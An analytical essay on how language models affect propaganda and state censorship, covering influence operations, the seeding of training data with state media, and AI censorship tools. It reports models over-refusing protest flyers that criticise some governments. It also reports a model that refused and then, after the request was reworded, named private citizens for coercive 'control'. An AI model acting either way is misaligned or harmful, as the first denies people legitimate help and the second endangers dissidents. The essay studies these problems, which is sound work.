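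DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet, belonged to a Russian influence operation. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 22,889 articles it published between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, the operators copied articles almost word for word, mostly from the right-wing American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. After that date, they used an OpenAI model to rewrite articles, many from Fox News and Russian state media, with a chosen political slant. They sometimes published the model's notes by mistake, including one that the article took a cynical tone towards the American government and NATO.

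After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in its busier months before AI. The researchers chose those months because output had dropped shortly before the switch, and a comparison with those weeks would have exaggerated the effect.

The articles also covered more varied subjects. A statistical model sorted their content into 28 topics, and the researchers calculated each article's entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is each topic's share of the text. Entropy is zero when an article has a single topic and rises as its content spreads more evenly over several. Average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45, but this measures variety within articles, so it is only indirect evidence that the site as a whole covered more subjects. The wider choice of sources is more direct evidence. With AI, the operators could take an ordinary news report and add the slant, whereas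 before they had needed articles that were already slanted.

Wack and colleagues tested whether quality suffered by surveying 880 Americans using 20 of the site's articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the switch and ten from after. Participants rated how much they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the website. Articles from both periods increased agreement with their claims. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and participants found the site equally credible in both periods.

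The study covers one site, and Wack and colleagues say they can't rule out that its operators changed other things in September 2023, such as staffing or budget. The survey also showed articles to people who might never have come across them. Most of the site's articles were background, meant to make it look like a real newspaper. The operators' main aim was to plant invented stories, including one that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated that story. AI's clearest benefit to this operation was making the background articles cheaper to produce.

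Influence operations also use AI for administrative work. The Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to draft employment contracts requiring loyalty to Russia and to score the radio station's staff. According to Anthropic, Iranian propaganda institutions used Claude to write manuals and campaign plans that would otherwise have needed a team of planners. View counts don't measure this saved labor, but it could let a government run more operations with the same staff.

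Documents leaked from GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company, point to more ambitious uses. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reported that the company appeared to be targeting Hong Kong and Taiwan with campaigns built with generative AI. This cautious wording is justified, because internal documents are good evidence of what a company planned or wanted to sell, but not of how many people its posts reached or whether anyone changed their mind. Evidence of reach and persuasion is lacking across the field. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

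### Limits of the evidence

An AI company can see only what its own users do. OpenAI learned of the Takaichi campaign because one person used ChatGPT for the paperwork, and it could not observe the models that the Chinese teams said they ran themselves. Operators who use only local models will not appear in any company's report, so the known cases probably over-represent careless operators. A company also cannot track material once a user posts it elsewhere, so OpenAI and Anthropic rely on public searches and other companies' data to judge reach. Those searches miss posts that platforms have already deleted.

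The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its selection as the most notable and novel activity it found, so it isn't a sample of typical misuse. The companies also have a commercial stake in the subject. In its June report, OpenAI described Chinese posts against the data centres that its industry depends on, and false claims that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. Opponents of data centres could reasonably worry that such a report would make their objections look foreign in origin. But OpenAI called the debate legitimate and found no sign that the campaign had shifted opinion.

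Low engagement is a particularly poor measure of harm when the target is one person, because a threat can harm a dissident even if nobody else reads it. In the status reports that OpenAI saw, the user claimed that some dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up entirely. Three of the accounts named as targets were still active at the end of November 2025, but X had restricted one of them, and dozens of impostor accounts had reportedly been set up to crowd it out of search results.

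Chinese security agencies have also used AI against critics without publishing anything. In one case, a user whom Anthropic linked to a police academy asked Claude for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest. Claude refused at first, but after the user reworded the request, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which included close monitoring and coercive questioning.

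## Do language models strengthen or weaken state control of information?

A government can influence a chatbot without any power over the company that makes it. Language models learn from the web, and a state that controls its country's media decides much of what the web contains in that country's language. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) reports six studies that tested this idea. The studies focused on American models and on Chinese state-coordinated media, meaning news that the government has scripted or selected for publication.

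### Chinese state media in American models

The researchers began with CulturaX, an open collection of web text that developers use to train models. They compared its roughly 190 million Chinese documents with 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and with 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They counted how often each five-word sequence appeared in each document, then calculated the cosine similarity of two documents' counts, which is 0 if the documents share no sequence and 1 if their counts are identical. They treated a score of at least 0.2 as a match because web pages also contain menus and advertisements, which lower the score. People who read the matched pairs generally suspected copying.

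About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent, matched. The share was higher among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, and reached 24 per cent for those that mentioned meetings of the Communist Party's Central Committee. For football and the weather, it was close to the overall rate. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so excluding those sites would not remove most of this material.

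Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports that copied state text is 41 times more common than Chinese-language Wikipedia. This somewhat overstates the gap, because it compares state text copied anywhere on the web with pages on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, state text was 12 times more common.

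OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the researchers looked for signs that the companies' models had memorised state-coordinated media. They gave five models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of such media. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The state phrases were harder to predict than the ordinary ones, which makes it less likely that the models were guessing stock phrases they had never seen.

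Only one of the six studies changed a model's training data and measured the effect, so the causal claim depends on it. The researchers took Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta trained on very little Chinese text, and gave three versions of it extra pretraining. They used government-scripted articles for one, unscripted articles on similar topics from state-controlled media for another, and ordinary Chinese web pages for the third. After 6,400 scripted articles, GPT-4o judged the model's answers in Chinese more favourable to the Chinese government than the base model's almost 80 per cent of the time. The other two kinds of text had the same effect, but weaker. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the base model said yes. After 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China "is a democratic country".

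This is good evidence that scripted news can shift a model's answers, and that it does so more than other Chinese news on similar subjects. It doesn't show how much such news has shifted ChatGPT's or Claude's answers. The scripted articles came at the end of Llama 2's pretraining, and the last text in training probably affects a model most. In a commercial model's training data, the same articles are scattered through a much larger collection.

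The effect on Llama 2 was strongest in Chinese, so the researchers expected commercial models to favour the Chinese government more in Chinese than in English. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions asked in Chinese and in English. They saw each pair of answers in a single language and could not tell which answer had been translated. On questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3 per cent of the time. On other questions the figure was 52.8 per cent, close to chance. When an AI model judged the answers, the figure for China ranged from 68.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet to 88.2 per cent for Claude Opus, a larger model.

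The change of language clearly caused these differences, since nothing else about the questions changed. State media's role is less clear, because Chinese speakers might write more warmly about their country without government influence. But patriotism doesn't easily explain why several models also answered more favourably about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, nor does it explain why scripted news shifted Llama 2's answers more than ordinary Chinese web pages did.

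Real users' questions produced the same pattern. The researchers took 822 questions mentioning Xi or the Party from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and another 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. They also sampled political requests that people wrote to ChatGPT in Chinese. Half were for text such as school essays and work documents, and 30 per cent sought information or opinions. Students and office workers may therefore recirculate some official phrasing under their own names.

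The last study compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of its main language, which excluded widely shared languages such as Arabic and Spanish. The researchers asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions, in English and in the local language. The less press freedom a country had, the more the models' answers in its own language favoured the government. This is a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from others in many ways, including how much they publish online. The researchers partly addressed this by asking similar questions about the United States and China in each language. The pattern did not appear in those answers, so these languages don't simply produce more favourable answers about every government.

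The paper's models were out of date by the time it appeared. The team repeated the tests of memorisation, language and country on newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the findings held. Across countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Newer models complete more of the state phrases from memory, according to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, though they also received an extra instruction to continue the text without comment. The new country comparison excludes questions a model refused, which the original had counted, according to *Cross-National Audit*, another page on the site. This hardly affects GPT-5.5, which refused 2.5 per cent of the questions, but DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6 per cent. The causal evidence still comes from an experiment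 on Llama 2 and a repeat of it on Llama 3.1, both old models.

### Deliberate seeding

Waight and colleagues have no evidence that governments were trying to influence chatbots. Intent is more plausible in Russia's case. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). Sadeghi and Blachez, who work for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, think the network is aimed more at chatbots than at human readers. They quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told a conference of Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". When Sadeghi and Blachez tested ten chatbots on false claims from the network, the chatbots repeated the claims 33 per cent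 of the time.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, dispute this account. They point out that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of questions, and they accuse it of using obscure prompts and of counting answers that mentioned a false claim only to flag it as disinformation. In their own test, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland, which produced 416 answers. Only 5 per cent of the answers supported a false claim, and 8 per cent cited a Pravda site. Almost all of those citations came in reply to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories, such as those about biological laboratories in Armenia.

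Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda because of "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. They argue that if Russia had successfully "groomed" the models, Pravda links would have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions. This inference is weak, because a propagandist who wants to reach chatbots would do best to write about subjects that nobody else covers. Successful seeding and a data void could therefore produce the same result. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone can create a void deliberately. Their test does show that an ordinary user asking about a well-reported subject is unlikely to get Pravda's version, although 13 questions on a single day in April 2025 are a small basis even for that conclusion.

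Later tests fit this narrower conclusion. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 per cent of 128 answers. The researchers had looked for subjects with little or no mainstream coverage, so the figure describes the worst case. InternetUA's *Дослідження: ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) describes a study by the British think tank Demos of 3,000 answers about claims from a single sanctioned Russian organisation. About one answer in six supported the claims, another 31 per cent used them without naming their source, and 52 per cent rebutted them.

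In the largest test, *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) collected 18,263 answers to election questions from four AI search assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources that hostile states owned or influenced in 34.6 per cent of answers in Russian, almost nine times the share in Latvian (4.0 per cent), and in 9.8 per cent of answers in English. Citing a source does not mean endorsing it. A targeted campaign might have raised the share before the vote, but it did not rise, and the researchers mainly blame the way the assistants choose sources.

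These tests mostly concern what a chatbot finds when it searches the web, whereas Waight and colleagues studied what a model learns in pretraining. A company can block a bad source from its search results much more easily than it can remove what a model has learned. Not all companies block even well-known sources. The European Union has blocked the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik since 2022, but most chatbots still give users access to their content, according to a Reporters Without Borders investigation described in The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). Seeded text can also reach pretraining through more respectable sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia contributors had regularly cited Pravda pages, and developers train many models on Wikipedia.

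### Censorship that users can't see

People who think language models strengthen state control usually start by arguing that chatbots can repeat state propaganda without showing its source. A reader of the *People's Daily* knows who publishes it, but a chatbot can give the same position in its own words, as if it were neutral. Brandon Stewart, who co-wrote the *Nature* paper, calls this laundering in UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web*. Ethan Zuckerman, a writer on technology, treats what the paper found as a threat to informed democracy (*How AI learned to love the Chinese Communist Party*, 2026).

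Research on older forms of censorship gives a reason to expect hidden control to work well. *Authoritarian Data Politics in Singapore* (2026) summarises a 2018 book by Margaret Roberts, who also co-wrote the *Nature* paper. Roberts distinguishes censorship that frightens people, which works only if they notice it, from censorship that makes information inconvenient to find or buries it under official messages. People who don't notice censorship are less likely to react against it. A fluent answer that repeats the official position is less noticeable than a blocked web page, so if Roberts is right, Chinese models' recent shift from refusing to answer to endorsing the official position should make their censorship more effective. However, her argument predates chatbots, whose users may be more suspicious than she would expect.

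American models can also restrict criticism of governments that have no authority over their users. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models to write protest flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. The models refused 34 per cent of requests about countries that restrict speech and 14 per cent of requests about freer ones, although the researchers sent every request from Australia. *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping and wrote all five against Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused no requests for any country, so a developer can evidently avoid the problem.

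The Oversight Board calls this possible "censorship-by-proxy" but could not determine the cause. Excessive caution looks more likely than state propaganda in the training data, though either would leave a dissident abroad without the flyer they asked for. When the models gave opinions, they were more likely to recommend supporting the freer governments. They also more often advised against protesting in restrictive countries, but usually because of the danger to protesters.

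### Models as censors

Governments can also use language models to read what citizens write. In March 2025, TechCrunch's *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* described a dataset of 133,000 examples for a model that flags content the Chinese government would consider sensitive. The examples included a complaint about rural poverty, a report about a corrupt Party member and a plea for help against police extorting money from business owners. According to *Leaked Dataset Reveals China Is Using AI to Scale Online Censorship*, the data came from an unsecured server, and the model was also meant to look for satire about current leaders. The dataset's origin is unknown. It shows that somebody was building such a system, but not how well the system worked or how widely it was used.

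A language model can often recognise satire, or a complaint that avoids banned words, which a keyword filter would miss, so it could replace much tedious monitoring work. China's "public opinion monitoring" industry employs tens of thousands of people, according to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025).

The main doubt about AI censorship systems concerns their training data. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes what scholars call the "authoritarian data problem", in which the more a state represses speech, the fewer examples of dissent it has for training a censor. Citizens also keep inventing puns and code words that are missing from the training data. Nathan Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, notes that Chinese platforms still need people to judge ambiguous posts. He advises Chinese dissidents on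 foreign platforms to write plainly so that they don't give censors new code words.

Censors can look for examples abroad. Yang and Roberts argued in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023) that propaganda and censorship in autocracies affect models built in democracies, as the *Nature* studies later found, and that text from democracies helps autocracies build AI for repression. Law thinks foreign text only partly fills the gap, because people criticise the government differently on X than on Weibo. He cites simulations in which adding foreign text did not make up for the biased domestic data.

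Law's own opening example suggests that censors can still act quickly. In September 2025, microphones at a military parade caught Xi and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. Soon afterwards, a WeChat user reported that a private joke about Xi and immortality had never reached a colleague. Blocking it required only a person to notice the subject and add it to a list, not a large training set. A censorship system that combines human judgement with automatic enforcement can work with a fairly mediocre model.

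Another objection is that effective censorship can deprive rulers of information they need. The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Foreign Affairs* that autocracies struggle to collect honest data because officials whose careers depend on the numbers manipulate them. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) restates the argument against the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had suggested that centralised data could give dictatorships a decisive advantage. The three political scientists think machine learning can't fix this problem because it is political. The leaked dataset, for example, contains complaints about poverty and corrupt police that a government needs to hear, and a better censor would hide them more thoroughly unless officials read what it catches. That would leave the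 regime worse informed without informing its citizens any better.

### What escapes control

Language models may weaken censorship partly because of how they work. A useful Chinese model must be trained on a lot of text, including foreign text, so it can contain information that Chinese newspapers are not allowed to print. Its answers are also hard to filter consistently because their wording varies. Anyone who downloads an open-weight version can run it without the filter and try to train out the official positions.

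These leaks mostly help people who already suspect that something is missing. Censorship by inconvenience, as Roberts describes it, can be incomplete and still work if most people don't bother to look further. Retraining a model or asking the same question five times takes considerable effort. The retrained models that Ozerov and Colville's team tested also sometimes reverted to the official line.

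Wenhao Ma notes in ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies have built models that compete worldwide despite censorship. Ma recalls that many observers expected censorship to hurt such models commercially by making them less capable or less trusted. They made these predictions in 2023, when Baidu launched its chatbot Ernie with a recorded demonstration and testers soon found subjects it would not discuss. The popularity of Qwen among developers who adapt open-weight models supports Ma's point.

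The strong version of the prediction, that censorship would keep Chinese models from competing, has therefore failed. A developer who wants a cheap model to write code or answer customers has little reason to care what it says about Tiananmen. But adoption is a poor measure of trust, because people can use a model for programming and ignore its political answers. Censorship may still be a serious drawback in journalism, education or research on China, where those answers matter more. Commercial success abroad can also spread Beijing's official positions through products built on Chinese models.

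The effect on people inside China is harder to judge. The *Nature* studies measured chatbots' answers, not users' beliefs, and China blocks the American chatbots they tested. Chinese users mostly have domestic models, and Waight and colleagues found one of these, DeepSeek-R1, more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99 per cent of their questions. Whether such a chatbot leaves someone worse informed depends on what that person would otherwise have read. It might tell a user of Baidu's censored search engine something new, but a student who used to get around the firewall to read foreign sites could learn less by asking DeepSeek instead. An experiment to measure the effect would have to follow both kinds of user.
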